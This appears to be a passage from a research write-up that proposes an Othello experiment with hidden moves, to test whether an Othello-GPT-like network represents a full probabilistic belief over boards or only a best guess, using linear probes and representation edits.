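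The variant in which trapped discs disappear leaves much less doubt about which game is being played. It allows a move next to any of the player's own discs, so it has far more legal moves, and a transcript that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. Of 20 million variant games, about 19,500 should be legal as ordinary Othello at move 5, and only about 19 at move 10. On longer transcripts that fit both games, probes read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the variant's board with 67%. Chawla and colleagues describe this as an early commitment to one game. But a network with a full belief would also gain almost nothing by keeping the variant's board, so the result doesn't favour a best guess over a full belief.

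### Othello with missing moves

A more direct test would keep the rules fixed and hide some of the moves. It needs only the original set-up and a program that tracks several boards at once:

1. Generate random legal games, and in most of them replace one to three moves with a question mark, choosing the places at random.
2. Train a network like Othello-GPT to predict the next visible move.
3. For each transcript, list every board that is still possible, with a weight. At a visible move, delete the boards on which it is illegal, divide each remaining weight by that board's number of legal moves, and play the move. At a question mark, replace each board with all its successors and share its weight equally among them.
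4. Merge identical boards and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

The resulting weights are the exact belief. Visible moves never add boards to the list. If about ten moves are legal at each question mark, one missing move leaves at most about ten boards, two leave at most about a hundred, and three leave at most about a thousand, which a computer can easily handle.

Take the transcript C5, ?, F4. White's missing reply was C4, C6 or E6, each with probability 1/3. Black couldn't have played F4 after C4. After C6 Black had four legal moves, and after E6 five, so the weights are in the ratio 1/4 to 1/5. The belief is 5/9 for C6 and 4/9 for E6. The two boards differ on four squares:

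| Square | If White played C6 | If White played E6 |
|---|---|---|
| C6 | white | empty |
| D5 | white | black |
| E5 | black | white |
| E6 | empty | white |

White can now play B5, C4, D3, F3 or F5 on the first board, and B5, C3, C4, E3 or G3 on the second. The rival hypotheses give different numbers:

| What the network holds | Chance that D5 is white | Prediction for D3 | Prediction for E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
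| Full belief | 0.56 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| List of possible boards, equally weighted | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Best guess | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |

The first two rows have similar values here, but they differ more in longer games. Suppose two boards start out equally likely, and one has twice as many legal moves as the other on three turns in a row. If the players choose moves that both boards allow, the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of the board with fewer legal moves. The full belief then gives that board a probability of 0.89, while the equally weighted list still gives it 0.50.

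A network that held a separate belief for each square would also give D5 a 0.56 chance of being white, but it would misjudge combinations of squares. Exactly one of D5 and E5 is white, yet separate beliefs would give a probability of about 0.25 that neither is. B5 is legal on both boards only because one of those two discs is white, so such a network should underrate B5 unless it learned to compensate.

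The causal-state hypothesis makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that the network represents the full belief, except where two possible boards have identical futures. There it predicts that a probe can't recover the separate probabilities of the two boards. To test whether the network keeps only next-move predictions, one would compare histories that give the same next-move probabilities but different beliefs, as in RRXOR.

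The probe should be a linear map fitted on complete transcripts, where every target is 0 or 1, and then applied to transcripts with gaps. Because its training targets include no intermediate probabilities, the map can't have learned to produce the right ones from some other signal. If its output for D5 is about 0.56, the graded value must come from the network itself. If the outputs are consistently off, a second map fitted to the exact beliefs could show whether the network stores them in another form, such as log odds.

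Editing the network's representation of the board would test whether the network uses it. Suppose an edit to all four squares changes the represented probability of the first board from 5/9 to another value $p$. If the network uses a full belief, its predictions should become $p/5$ for D3 and $(1-p)/5$ for E3. If it uses a best guess, both predictions should jump when $p$ passes one half. Unlike a half-flipped disc in ordinary Othello-GPT, these intermediate cases have exact correct answers, and the network would have trained on many of them.

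The work on several processes suggests that separate beliefs about squares would appear first, and that correlations between squares would appear later, if at all. A poor match with the full belief could reflect a tendency to represent only a single best guess, but eight layers might also be too few to follow several boards at once. Repeating the test on networks of different depths would help distinguish these explanations, because adding layers should improve the match only if depth is the limit.
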